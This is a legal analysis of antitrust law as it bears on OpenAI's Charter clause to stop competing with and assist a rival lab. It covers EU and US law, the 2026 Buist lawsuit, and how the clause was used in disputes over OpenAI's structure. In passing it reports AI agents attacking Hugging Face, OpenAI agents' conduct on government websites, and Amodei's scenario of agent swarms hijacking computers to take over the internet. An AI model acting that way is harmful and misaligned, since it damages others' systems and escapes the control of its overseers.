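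Sending the information through an outside assessor would reduce the antitrust risk but not eliminate it. According to Arnold & Porter's *Antitrust Agency Insights* (2026), the Justice Department filed a statement on 25 March 2026 in a lawsuit involving turkey producers and a third-party benchmarking service. The filing is another reason for the assessor to report only whether each lab is complying. AI labs are already nervous about much smaller exchanges of information. The International Center for Law & Economics cites an April 2026 Bloomberg report that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had started sharing information about attempts to copy their models, but were unsure how much they could lawfully share.

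### The same contract under European law

EU law would probably apply to a deal between two American labs, because both sell their models in Europe. Article 101(1) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements that restrict competition, and the European Commission can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover. Hua and Belfield (2021), in *AI & Antitrust*, analyse OpenAI's clause under Article 101 in more detail than anyone has under American law.

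Hua and Belfield argue that Article 101(1) does not apply to OpenAI's promise if the company made it alone. But if competitors replied with similar promises, the Commission could see the exchange as a way of reaching a common understanding. In 2016 it took a similar preliminary view of shipping companies that publicly announced future price increases. The companies changed their practices, and the case ended without a finding that they had broken the law. Hua and Belfield advise OpenAI not to persuade competitors to adopt the clause. Labs could break EU law by agreeing to adopt it, even if none ever had to stop competing.

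A contract to carry out the promise would be a separate risk. The EU automatically exempts some joint research between companies, but a stop-and-assist deal would have trouble qualifying. To qualify, competitors in an existing market can have a combined share of at most 25%, and whatever their share, they may not limit output or eliminate competition in innovation. Hua and Belfield relied on the 2010 rules, but the 2023 regulation that replaced them keeps the 25% limit.

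Without that exemption, the Commission would examine the deal individually. Hua and Belfield expect it to be most concerned if both labs could have built advanced AI independently, if they were close to finishing, and if no other strong competitor remained. The second condition is a problem for the Charter, under which OpenAI promises to act only when a rival is close. Hua and Belfield advise labs to start cooperating as early as possible, when the loss of competition is smaller. OpenAI could follow that advice by starting joint safety work now, but not by stopping its own work earlier, since nobody would yet know which lab to help.

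In the *Irish Beef* case of 2008, the EU's highest court also ruled on a scheme by meat processors to cut their industry's excess capacity by about a quarter. The companies that stayed in the market would compensate those that closed their plants. The court held that the scheme's purpose was to restrict competition, so nobody had to prove harmful effects, even though the industry was in economic difficulty. Hua and Belfield advise that OpenAI move its researchers to safety work rather than shut down its AI development, which would make a deal look less like this one.

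European law allows the labs a defense that the American per se rule would not. Under Article 101(3), companies can justify any restrictive agreement, even one whose purpose is to restrict competition, if they prove that it meets four conditions.

| Condition | OpenAI's best argument | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The agreement improves products or technical progress | Pooled testers and tools make the leader's AGI safer | OpenAI must prove the improvement with evidence |
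| Consumers get a fair share of the benefit | Users of AGI are safer | The benefit must outweigh higher prices and less choice |
| The restriction is indispensable | The leader will cut testing short while OpenAI is racing it | Audits or shared testing might achieve the same with OpenAI still competing |
| Substantial competition remains | Google and other labs carry on | The more competition remains, the less the deal slows the race |

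The fourth condition produces what Hua and Belfield call a "catch-22". A deal that ended the race would be illegal for that reason, while a legal deal would leave enough strong competitors to keep the leader rushing. They suggest a deal that greatly weakens the race but preserves some real competition. They also expect this outcome anyway, because some labs will never agree to stop competing. If Google remained close behind Anthropic, for example, OpenAI's deal would be easier to defend but would give Anthropic less extra time.

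Proving the safety benefit may be just as hard. Competition authorities normally assume that rivalry gives consumers better products, including safer ones, so the labs would have to show that racing makes AI more dangerous. OpenAI's security failures in 2026 show that a leading lab can be careless, but they don't show that competition made it so. Hua and Belfield therefore recommend relying partly on ordinary savings, such as those from combining complementary staff and equipment, which are easier to measure. Such savings could help justify a contract to lend testers, but they do little to justify a halt.

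The Commission has since become more open to wider benefits. Its 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors let companies count some benefits to society, such as cleaner air, if most of the customers who bear the cost also benefit. A lower risk of catastrophe would benefit everyone, including these customers. But the guidelines deal with sustainability, and it is uncertain whether the Commission would accept AI safety under that heading.

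If both the promise and the contract broke the rules, the Commission could treat them as one long infringement. This could increase the fine, and the five-year limit for imposing it would start only when the infringement ended. Labs that published matching clauses in one year and signed a contract several years later might be liable for the whole period.

Felstead announced a further paper comparing the clause under American, EU and Australian law, but it does not appear to have been published by early December 2026. Australia also bans agreements between competitors to restrict output, but its competition regulator can authorise one in advance if the public benefit outweighs the harm. The labs could ask the regulator to approve the agreement on safety grounds, without having to claim that stopping was good for competition. An authorisation would protect them only under Australian law, so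 they would still face the same risk in American and European courts.

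## Legal routes to cooperation and the 2026 lawsuit over slowing down

Unlike Australia's regulator, no American antitrust agency has a general power to authorise a restrictive agreement in advance. OpenAI and a rival would have to rely on narrower procedures and laws, most of which suit shared safety research much better than a promise to stop competing.

### Asking the Justice Department

A company can request a business review letter from the Justice Department to find out whether the department would sue over a plan. The department can reply that it does not presently intend to sue, that it will sue, or that it declines to say. It reviews only conduct that has not begun, so labs that are already cooperating cannot use a letter to clear what they have done.

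A favourable letter gives labs limited protection. Felstead points out that it states only the department's present intention, which can change. State attorneys general and customers can still sue. Felstead suggests that labs may have avoided the procedure because a refusal to answer would leave them more uncertain than before and afraid of an investigation.

Most requests concern joint ventures or exchanges of information, so a letter could suit a joint testing programme. It would suit a stop-and-assist contract less well, because the department would want to know who the rival was, which research OpenAI would stop and for how long, and OpenAI could not say until a rival was close. The department can work quickly, and in 2020 it promised to answer requests about Covid projects within seven days. But if a contract might be illegal per se, the department would probably refuse to say whether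 it would sue, or threaten to do so.

Until December 2024, labs could consult Justice Department and FTC guidelines on collaborations between competitors, which the agencies then withdrew. Under the guidelines, the agencies presumed that some projects were lawful, such as those whose partners had at most 20% of the market, or research projects with at least three comparable independent competitors. Neither presumption applied to agreements that were illegal per se, so the guidelines would have been more useful for joint testing than for a halt. In November 2025, Felstead urged the agencies to write new guidelines with a safe harbour for AI safety work. Whether they have since replaced the old ones is unconfirmed.

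### Protection for joint research

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993 is the most useful existing law for safety research. It requires courts to judge covered joint research under the rule of reason. Companies that notify the federal antitrust agencies of their project can also limit a plaintiff to actual rather than triple damages, and may recover their legal fees if they win.

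Felstead thinks the Act would probably cover labs that jointly design tests or exchange technical benchmarks. The protection applies to people "making or performing a contract", so labs that cooperate informally might not get it.

The Act does not protect agreements that restrict how a participant markets or provides its products, so Felstead concludes that a development pause may fall outside it. Another exclusion fits the stop-and-assist clause even more closely, because the Act does not protect restrictions on participants' other research unless they are reasonably required to protect confidential information or the project's results. The Act could therefore cover a temporary limit on what borrowed testers do next, but not OpenAI's promise to end its own frontier research. That promise would not automatically be illegal, but it would be subject to ordinary antitrust rules, including the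 per se rule.

Felstead proposes amending the Act to allow pauses that reduce a demonstrated risk, through a transparent, time-limited and reviewable process. A newly discovered vulnerability or an unexpected capability, for example, could trigger a pause. Even this amendment would probably not cover OpenAI's clause, which has no obvious end date and takes effect when a careful rival is ahead. To cover it, Congress would have to add the danger of the race itself to the list of triggers.

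### A new safe harbour

Congress has created an antitrust exemption for a similar problem. Under the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, private companies can exchange information about cyber threats and help each other deal with them without violating antitrust law. The exemption does not cover dividing markets or exchanging information about "future competitive planning", which would include the date OpenAI meant to cancel a training run.

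The Law Reform Institute used this exemption as a model for its draft Collaboration on Frontier Model Risks Act. The May 2025 draft would protect companies that exchange "information or assistance" to prevent, investigate or mitigate a risk from a frontier model. The institute also proposed letting the agencies ask a court to stop anticompetitive conduct that the exemption would otherwise protect. Felstead thinks the proposal has considerable merit.

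The word "assistance" would cover much of OpenAI's promise to help a rival. OpenAI could lend testers, and perhaps computing capacity for safety work, and customers could not sue over it. The promise to stop competing is harder to fit under that word. OpenAI could argue that stopping is a form of assistance, but courts read antitrust exemptions narrowly, and a judge would expect Congress to say so explicitly if it meant to let competitors stop competing.

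*OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google Join Forces for Safety as Antitrust Concerns Mount* (Yildirim, 2026) reports that Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff introduced a bill in July 2026 to give AI labs antitrust exemptions for safety coordination. The bill's title, the Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act, suggests a focus on attacks and security rather than the pace of research.

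### Government orders and waivers

A lab that stops because the law requires it to does not violate antitrust law. A government order is therefore the safest route to a halt, but Congress would probably have to pass a law before anyone could issue one. The order would also have to be legally binding. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum* (1940), oil companies argued that federal officials had known about and tacitly approved their scheme to raise prices, and the Supreme Court held that this gave them no immunity.

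The Justice Department and the FTC cannot grant a full antitrust waiver. They can decline to bring a case, but only Congress can stop customers from suing under the Sherman Act. Congress has done so for one kind of agreement. Section 708 of the Defense Production Act lets the President consult industry and approve voluntary agreements that help provide for national defence, and companies that carry out such an agreement have a defence against antitrust claims. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used this power in 2020 to coordinate supplies of medical equipment.

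Section 708 could in principle cover a contract to halt and assist, because its antitrust defence applies to any action taken to carry out an approved agreement. Felstead mentions it only as a subject for further work. The administration would in effect be sponsoring OpenAI's withdrawal from competition, because the government would have to find that national defence needs justified the agreement, and the Attorney General would have to find that a less anticompetitive agreement could not reasonably achieve the same purpose.

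| Route | Shared safety research | OpenAI's halt | Protection from customers' lawsuits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business review letter | A good fit | The department would probably decline to answer or object | None |
| 1993 research act | Mostly covered | Not covered | Lower damages and the rule of reason |
| Safe harbour on the 2025 draft | Covered | Probably not covered | Complete, for the conduct it covers |
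| Government order | Covered if the order requires it | Covered if the order requires it | Complete |
| Defense Production Act agreement | Covered if the government approves | Possibly covered | A defence for approved actions |

### The call to slow down

In September 2026 the leading labs began discussing in public whether to slow down together, without any of these protections. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second was the attack on Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

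Amodei's plan has three steps. First, each lab would give outside evaluators access like an employee's, which Anthropic promised to do regardless of what other labs did. Labs in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and on "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress". Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Amodei thought an extra year or two before models reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger, but wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

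Amodei acknowledged that some of the coordination in the second step would be "legally challenging" and would need government support. According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), the essay asks the government to mediate the labs' discussions "or at least enable" them, through "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Such a waiver would let OpenAI and Anthropic discuss how a stop-and-assist agreement might work but not sign one, and it might not protect a later agreement on pace.

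Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*, reports that Altman wrote on 12 September, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier", and that Musk posted "Dario is right". Altman also wanted federal safety requirements, but two days later he said that OpenAI did not need to wait for an antitrust exemption or new legislation before starting work. On 15 September Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of policy, said the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. He did not expect to need a waiver, and cited airlines, which are allowed to share sensitive information for safety reasons.

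The two companies' legal positions conflict less than they seem to, because Lehane's airline example is about sharing information, while Amodei's second step includes limits on progress. Labs can probably share most safety findings under existing law, as Lehane believes, but an agreement about how fast to improve their models carries the risks that worried Amodei.

### Buist v. Anthropic

On 18 September four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX's AI division and Google in a federal court in northern California. They pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini, and want to represent other paying subscribers across the country. The plaintiffs allege that the four companies violated Section 1 by agreeing to slow improvements to their competing products, so that subscribers get less for their money. They want triple damages, an injunction and a jury trial.

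The complaint relies on the September statements by Amodei, Altman, Musk and Lehane, and describes the agreement as "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, had also publicly agreed with Amodei's proposals. According to Stan, the complaint contains no leaked emails, confidential witnesses or minutes of meetings. The plaintiffs trace the coordination to July, when senior employees of several labs signed a statement acknowledging "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development and asked the government to support a global effort to slow automated AI research.

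The plaintiffs treat Amodei's request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew they were coordinating, and Altman's refusal to wait for one as evidence of intent. If a court accepted this argument, labs would have a reason not to ask about the law, because requesting a business review letter for a stop-and-assist contract would create the same kind of evidence.

The plaintiffs object that the companies took a "shortcut" by agreeing on collective restraint. They do not claim that the safety concerns are fake. According to Huamani (2026) in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, they also accept that a company may decide on its own to slow down. Nor do they object to the labs asking Congress for regulation or an exemption, a sensible concession because American law generally protects companies that lobby together, even for a law that would reduce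 competition.

The companies did not immediately comment on the lawsuit. Press coverage ends with the filing, and it is unconfirmed whether they have since answered the complaint or asked the judge to dismiss it.

The defendants' most obvious argument is that nobody agreed to anything definite. "Dario is right" contains no date, limit or promise, and rivals can share an opinion about safety without making an agreement. The commitments on evaluators are more definite, but admitting an evaluator does not by itself reduce what a lab sells. Lehane's statement is the plaintiffs' best evidence because it confirms private contact, though working together on safety is not the same as agreeing to slow down. If the case survives a motion to dismiss, the plaintiffs could demand records of those talks.

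The plaintiffs would also have trouble proving a loss. Anthropic and OpenAI both released stronger models in November. They could reply that without an agreement these models would have been better or arrived sooner, but they would need evidence of what the labs had planned. OpenAI did pause its most advanced training a week after the lawsuit began, but its agents' conduct on government websites had given it a separate reason to do so.

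### What the lawsuit could settle

A dismissal for lack of an agreement would suggest that a lab can publicly say what it would do for safety, as OpenAI did in its published promise, and that competitors can applaud, without violating Section 1. The ruling would not protect a signed stop-and-assist contract, because the contract would itself be the agreement.

A judgment on whether safety can justify a slowdown would be much more informative. If the judge applied the rule of reason, the parties to a stop-and-assist contract could ask for the same treatment. But the two arrangements differ in ways that could help either side. The alleged slowdown restrains four companies but leaves them all in the market, while OpenAI's clause would remove one company from the race and restrain no others.

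A district judge's decision would not bind other judges, and the losing side could appeal. A settlement would leave the legal question open. The injunction could matter sooner. If the judge barred the defendants from any agreement about the pace of development, OpenAI could still halt alone while the order lasted, but it could not sign a contract with Anthropic or Google to halt, even if that contract would otherwise have been lawful.

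### The suspicion of a cartel

Critics had objected to the labs' plans before the lawsuit. Aidan Gomez, who runs the smaller AI company Cohere, accused the market leaders of using fear to bend competition rules and called the result "a cartel by another name". Gomez also has a commercial interest, but people without one have made similar arguments. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption "a ruse" and propose a way to structure safety talks without one. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives make AI more dangerous but objects to the industry policing itself. Karpf also notes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei proposed slowing it.

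Amodei had answered a related accusation in August, when investors and officials said Anthropic was seeking regulation that would protect it from competition. He replied that the company tries to make proposals that slow frontier companies while "*advantaging* smaller competitors" (Fortune, 2026). Many of the rules Anthropic had supported exempted companies with low revenue or spending.

This answer is fair as far as regulation goes. A slowdown among the leaders would also give smaller companies a chance to catch up, which a cartel would normally try to prevent. But it would still protect the leaders from one another, and smaller companies would lose their advantage if the leaders also wrote safety rules that only they could afford. FTC chair Andrew Ferguson said in September that "all of my alarm bells go off" when companies request regulation and an antitrust exemption together.

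A stop-and-assist agreement would raise a different suspicion because OpenAI would be giving up its position. It would be hard to accuse OpenAI of protecting itself unless the leading project paid it to leave, but the leading project would gain customers and lose a competitor. The labs would look less like a cartel if OpenAI received no share of the leader's profits, though OpenAI's shareholders would then have more reason to complain.

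### Official reactions

President Trump rejected the calls for regulation and described efforts to limit AI as part of a "conspiracy". Attorney General Todd Blanche declined to take a position on an antitrust exemption before consulting the rest of the administration. Ferguson was "deeply suspicious" of one, even though he had voted against withdrawing the old guidelines and might have seemed likely to support new ones. Senate Majority Leader John Thune expected any AI bill to be difficult to pass in the near term.

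On 29 September the White House announced an executive order and an accord with the industry. Trump and six AI companies signed the accord, which covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarises the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them.

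The accord creates no legally binding rules (Kanchwala, 2026, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*), so it is not a government order that would protect a halt. After the 1940 oil case, the labs could not rely on the President's approval as a defence either. Sharing methods for audits and internal controls would be fairly safe even without such an order.

The European Commission does not appear to have responded publicly to Amodei's proposal. Constantin observes that the EU has no waiver to grant, because it abolished individual exemptions in 2004. Since then, companies have had to judge for themselves whether an agreement meets the conditions of Article 101(3), though they can ask the Commission for informal guidance on a new question. In April 2020 it sent such guidance to an association of medicine makers that wanted to coordinate supplies for Covid patients.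 A letter about joint safety tests seems possible, but the Commission would be far less likely to approve the departure of a leading competitor. National courts would not have to follow its view.

### Shared limits and yielding

By November both companies were asking for rules that would apply to everyone. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines legislation with five elements, including speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. If Congress passed such a law, labs could slow down together without an exemption. Amodei still considers stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

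On 30 November, Altman and Brockman proposed that labs agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed human abilities. A lab would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before crossing each threshold, and the limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improved. They wrote that they "would rather never build superintelligence" than surrender humanity's control over its future. They argued that cautious labs would fall behind without shared rules, and said that OpenAI's September pause had come "at a real competitive cost".

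Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the post does not specify the first limit, who would check compliance or what would happen to a lab that broke the rules. It does suggest a measure, perplexity, which scores how well a model predicts text. A model that gave every correct next word a probability of one in eight would have a perplexity of 8, and better predictions lower the score. Perplexity is more precise than "close to building AGI", but scores are comparable only if labs use the same text and count words the same way, and reinforcement learning can make a model more capable without improving its predictions.

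Mutual limits could give the leading lab more time for safety work than one rival yielding to it. Suppose Anthropic is 12 months from AGI, OpenAI 15 and Google 16. Anthropic can spend three extra months on testing before OpenAI catches up. If OpenAI yields, Anthropic has four months, because Google is next. If all three agree that nobody may cross a threshold without six months of safety work, Anthropic can take the six months and keep its lead.

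Shared limits would therefore solve the problem of the third lab, which OpenAI's clause does not. Nobody would have to decide whether a rival had good values, and no company would have to give up its business. The limits would also be temporary for a lab that could prove its safeguards work, whereas a lab that yields to a rival may never be able to return. But every lab near the front would have to accept the limits, since Google could otherwise ignore them and overtake the others, while OpenAI can stop competing without anyone's permission.

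A private agreement on shared limits would carry at least as much antitrust risk as a stop-and-assist contract, because every participant would promise its competitors to hold back. The plaintiffs in *Buist* could cite the November post as another public offer, especially since OpenAI says there that it wants shared rules so that careful labs do not lose ground. The same limits would be lawful if a government imposed them.

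## How litigants and petitioners have used the clause

No litigant is known to have asked a court to enforce OpenAI's promise to stop competing with a rival and assist it. OpenAI's critics have instead cited the promise in the dispute over its corporate structure, mostly to argue that an ordinary for-profit company would be unlikely to keep it. Elon Musk, who brought the main lawsuit in that dispute, quoted other parts of the Charter.

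### Musk's complaints

Musk first sued OpenAI, Altman and Brockman in a San Francisco court on 29 February 2024. According to Musk's *Complaint* (2024), the founders had agreed that OpenAI would be a nonprofit developing AGI for humanity's benefit, and that it would keep its technology secret only for safety reasons. Musk called this the "Founding Agreement" and said OpenAI had broken it by hiding the design of GPT-4, its best model at the time, and licensing the model to Microsoft.

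Musk's complaint cited the Charter several times but never the stop-and-assist clause. He quoted the draft Altman emailed him in April 2018, including the commitment to avoid uses of AGI that "unduly concentrate power". He also cited the Charter to show that the board's only fiduciary duty was to humanity. By his account, after the board dismissed Altman in November 2023, a lawyer for OpenAI told director Helen Toner that investors might sue the directors if the company failed. Musk argued that the board had never owed investors a fiduciary duty. If he was right, those investors also could not have sued the board for yielding to a rival.

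Musk's lawyers presumably read the clause, because the passage they quoted comes just before it in the Charter, but they had good reasons to leave it out. Nobody was claiming in early 2024 that a careful rival was about to build AGI, so OpenAI had not broken the promise. Musk could not say that the clause had persuaded him to give most of his money, since about 80% of his $44 million in donations came in 2016 and 2017, before the Charter existed. He also wanted the court to declare that GPT-4 was already AGI, which would have made the clause irrelevant.

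Musk also owned a competitor, xAI. *Sam Altman's OpenAI comes out swinging against 'incoherent' and 'frivolous' Elon Musk* (Hetzner, 2024) reported that OpenAI already suspected the lawsuit was a ruse to get its technology. If Musk had quoted a promise to assist rivals, that suspicion would have been easier to believe.

Musk withdrew the case in June 2024, a day before a judge was due to consider OpenAI's request to dismiss it. He sued again that August in a federal court in northern California. In the first of the 15 counts in his federal *Complaint* (2024), which is for fraud, he presented the Charter as one of several false promises that had kept him donating. He quoted the same lines about concentrated power and the duty to humanity, then pointed out that he gave millions more in 2018. He did not specify in that count how much of the money came after April, when he first saw the draft.

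The lack of a signed agreement weakened Musk's position. The tax law scholar Luís Calderón Gómez told Fortune that with one, Musk would have "a very strong case". Without one, he was suing as a donor over how a charity was run, and the law professor Dana Brakman Reiser told Fortune (2024) that in general only other directors or an attorney general could bring that kind of suit. By May 2025, Musk's *Second Amended Complaint* (2025) included a claim for breach of charitable trust, which does not depend on a commercial contract.

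xAI was also a plaintiff by then, so the case included a company that was itself trying to build AGI. In theory, xAI could have argued that it was a project OpenAI had promised to assist. It would have had to show that it was ahead of OpenAI, and OpenAI would certainly have disputed that it was value-aligned.

### Encode's brief

In December 2024, Encode, a youth-led group that campaigns on AI safety, raised the clause in an amicus brief, which lets someone outside a case offer the judge an argument. Musk had asked the federal court for a preliminary injunction to stop OpenAI from restructuring before the trial. Judges consider the public interest when deciding such requests, so Encode argued that the public would be safer if a charity remained in control of OpenAI.

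In its *Motion for Leave to File Amicus Curiae Brief* (2024), Encode quotes the promise, asks how a company that had to seek returns for investors could legally keep it, and says OpenAI had not explained this. The question implies that a for-profit company could not keep the promise, which goes too far. The directors of a public benefit corporation could probably defend a well-informed decision to keep it. Encode's stronger point is that these directors owe the public no duty, so the public could not make them keep it.

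Encode also quoted a 2022 text message in which Altman wrote that the capped-profit structure "lets the board cancel all equity if needed for safety". Encode listed this as a separate safeguard, but it would also have made the promise to stop competing and assist a rival much easier to keep, because a board that could cancel its investors' equity would have had little to fear from their objections.

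Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted the brief, although OpenAI and Microsoft had not consented to it. In March 2025 she refused the injunction because Musk had not shown he was likely to win, but she offered him an early trial. She based her decision on the strength of Musk's own claims, so it does not show what she thought of the clause.

### The former employees' brief

On 11 April 2025, 12 former OpenAI employees, represented by the Harvard professor Lawrence Lessig, asked the judge to accept another brief opposing OpenAI's attempt to have the case dismissed. They argued that removing the nonprofit's control would betray employees and donors who had joined or supported OpenAI because of its mission and the Charter, according to MLex's *Former OpenAI employees say Microsoft, OpenAI should face Musk's US lawsuit* (2025).

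The brief describes what managers told staff, reportedly including Altman's statement at a company meeting around the end of 2020 that the nonprofit's oversight was "critical" to putting safety and broad benefits ahead of short-term profit (Firstpost). Fortune (2025) quotes a harsher declaration, which concludes that OpenAI had used the Charter and mission all along as "a facade" to manipulate its workforce and the public.

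These two criticisms conflict. One treats the Charter as a real commitment that the restructuring would break, while the other suggests that OpenAI never meant it. An employee who sued over relying on the promise could use either, because such a claim depends mainly on what the employee reasonably believed.

The former employees cited the clause directly, calling it the merge-and-assist clause. The Decoder quotes their argument that a restructured OpenAI "can no longer credibly commit" to it, because shareholders would want the company to "race ahead to catch up". Their argument concerns incentives rather than legality, and it is more convincing than Encode's, since shareholders could lose hundreds of billions of dollars if OpenAI honored the clause. But OpenAI faced pressure from investors under the nonprofit structure too, as Altman's return within five days of his dismissal showed.

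OpenAI answered that its nonprofit "isn't going anywhere" and that its mission would stay the same. In the statement, which NBC San Diego also carried, a spokesperson noted that the company was adopting the same structure as xAI and as Anthropic, "where some of these former employees now work". The statement did not mention the promise to yield. The remark about Anthropic hinted at a conflict of interest. That concern has some basis, because Anthropic is the rival most likely to benefit from the clause. But the former employees were asking only for the nonprofit to keep control of OpenAI, which would not have directly benefited Anthropic.

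Gonzalez Rogers refused to accept the brief, explaining in a footnote to her ruling on the motions to dismiss that it made factual assertions and did not help her with the legal issues. At that stage of a case, a judge assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true and asks whether they would justify a lawsuit, so evidence about company meetings has little use. Encode's brief, by contrast, had arrived when she had to consider the public interest. The former employees' evidence might have been more useful at trial, where lawyers could question them about it.

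### The 2026 verdict

Musk's case went to trial in the spring of 2026. The emails that came out in the litigation contain the full draft Charter, including the stop-and-assist clause, but it is unconfirmed whether either side presented that clause to the jury. Some testimony, including Kolter's account of delaying models, concerned OpenAI's safety governance.

OpenAI won in May because the jury found that Musk had brought both his charitable trust and unjust enrichment claims too late. Time limits of this kind generally run from when the plaintiff knew, or should have known, about the alleged wrong. After that finding, the jury did not need to decide whether OpenAI had promised to remain a nonprofit or had broken that promise. The status of any appeal is unconfirmed.

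The verdict therefore does not decide whether the Charter is only a statement of intent or whether a donor who relied on it would have a claim. It also would not prevent a suit over the promise to stop competing with a rival and assist it, because the limitations period would normally start only when a rival qualified and OpenAI refused to do so. OpenAI might reply that anyone who objected should have sued when it restructured in 2025, or when it published principles without the promise in 2026. That reply would be weak while the Charter remained on OpenAI's website as a description of the principles it will use.

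California's attorney general was not a party to Musk's case and is not bound by the result. The state generally gives its attorney general ten years to sue over a breach of charitable trust, so the filing deadline that defeated Musk's claims would be much less of a problem for the attorney general.

Even so, the case is discouraging for private plaintiffs. Musk had more money than any other donor, his own record of the founders' emails and a strong motive to continue. Yet he litigated for about 27 months, longer than the two years in the Charter's example, without getting a decision on what OpenAI had promised.

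### The open letter to the attorneys general

Less than two weeks after the former employees went to court, a group that included several former OpenAI employees published an open letter to the attorneys general of California and Delaware. According to Fortune, they also sent it to the nonprofit's board. The signatories included the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, the economists Joseph Stiglitz and Oliver Hart, Lessig, and Tyler Whitmer, the lawyer who had signed Encode's brief. Some of the people who took the clause to court therefore also took it to regulators.

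*Not for Private Gain* starts from the purpose stated in OpenAI's articles of incorporation, which is that AGI should benefit humanity, not that OpenAI should build it. The letter quotes Brockman making the same distinction in 2019: "our goal isn't to be the ones to build it". The signatories then cite the clause as a specific case in which racing to build AGI would harm the mission and OpenAI had committed to stop.

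The clause does not have to be a contract to be used this way, because the attorneys general could already enforce the directors' duty to the charity's purpose, a duty Delaware's Supreme Court had recognised in *Oberly v. Kirby* (1991). The signatories needed the Charter only as evidence of that purpose. They argued that no sale price could compensate the nonprofit for losing control of OpenAI. Musk's task was harder because he had to prove that OpenAI owed him something.

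The letter also uses the clause against one of OpenAI's arguments for growing quickly, that an American company must build AGI before China does. The signatories reply that OpenAI could offer its computing power, staff and technology to another American company or to the government. They describe the Charter's promise as covering "a related scenario". The scenarios are not very similar, since OpenAI made its promise to prevent a rushed race, while helping an American rival beat China would be a way to win one. But the promise does show that OpenAI had accepted in principle that helping a competitor could serve its mission better than competing.

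Another part of the letter lists six safeguards that the restructuring would put at risk. The stop-and-assist commitment is the sixth, marked "Yes" under the existing structure and "Unknown" under the proposed one. The signatories cited a March 2023 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, in which Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described the ability to stop competing and assist another organisation as a benefit of nonprofit control. This was awkward for the company, which now proposed to remove that control. The signatories also quoted Altman's 2018 remark about the Charter that "we made this public so the public would hold us accountable".

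The signatories urged the attorneys general to ask OpenAI whether the new company would recommit to the clause, and whether it considered other frontier companies "not mission aligned". The second question is harder to answer, because OpenAI would have to either explain why Anthropic was not mission aligned or concede that a rival could meet one of the clause's main conditions. The letter also lists the clause as one of six protections that the attorneys general should preserve.

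On 5 May 2025, after discussions with both attorneys general, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control after all. The October agreements included a condition about the Charter but none about the clause, although the campaign had specifically asked for one.

### Public Citizen's lawsuit

The consumer advocacy group Public Citizen wrote to California's attorney general about OpenAI three times in the first half of 2024. According to Musk's complaints, the letters concerned Altman's self-dealing and the for-profit company's influence over the nonprofit. Public Citizen suggested that if the nonprofit had abandoned its mission, it should be dissolved and the proceeds given to another charity. Like assisting a rival, this would take resources away from OpenAI, but they would go to a charity rather than another AI lab.

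On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. Claims Journal reported that the nonprofits want to block further development of the most advanced models and are relying on California's laws against unfair business practices and on company leaders' warnings about the danger. It is unconfirmed whether the complaint cites the Charter or the stop-and-assist clause.

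The clause would give these plaintiffs some useful evidence, because they could argue that the rushed race OpenAI warned of in 2018 has begun. But the promise fits their case badly, because OpenAI committed to help a careful rival finish building AGI and the plaintiffs want all five companies to stop. The Charter would also be evidence mainly against OpenAI, since the other four defendants did not write it.

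Musk's first complaint and California's 2026 lawsuit over the attack on Hugging Face relied on the same unfair-competition law. Private plaintiffs who use it must show that they lost money or property, but the attorney general does not have to. A ChatGPT subscriber suing over the clause would therefore have to show, for example, that they had paid for the service because OpenAI had promised to yield, which few customers could honestly claim.

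If the plaintiffs won, a court order would stop OpenAI from competing even if no rival qualified under the clause, and OpenAI would not have to assist anyone. The order would also apply to every major American lab at once, so no defendant could gain by overtaking the others. The consumers in *Buist v. Anthropic* instead want an order against any agreement to slow down. Labs could in principle comply with both orders, because a court-ordered halt is not an agreement.

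### Which uses have had an effect

The clause has been more useful in negotiations over OpenAI's structure than in court.

| Use | Who has tried it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence of OpenAI's purpose | *Not for Private Gain* | The nonprofit kept control, though the letter was only one source of pressure |
| Evidence that restructuring would cause harm | Encode and the former employees | The judge refused the injunction and did not accept the employees' brief |
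| Evidence of a broken promise | Musk, using other lines of the Charter | The jury found that his claims came too late |
| Ground for standing (the right to sue) | Nobody is known to have used the clause this way | Untested |
| Term to preserve in a settlement | *Not for Private Gain* | Both states obtained a commitment about the Charter |

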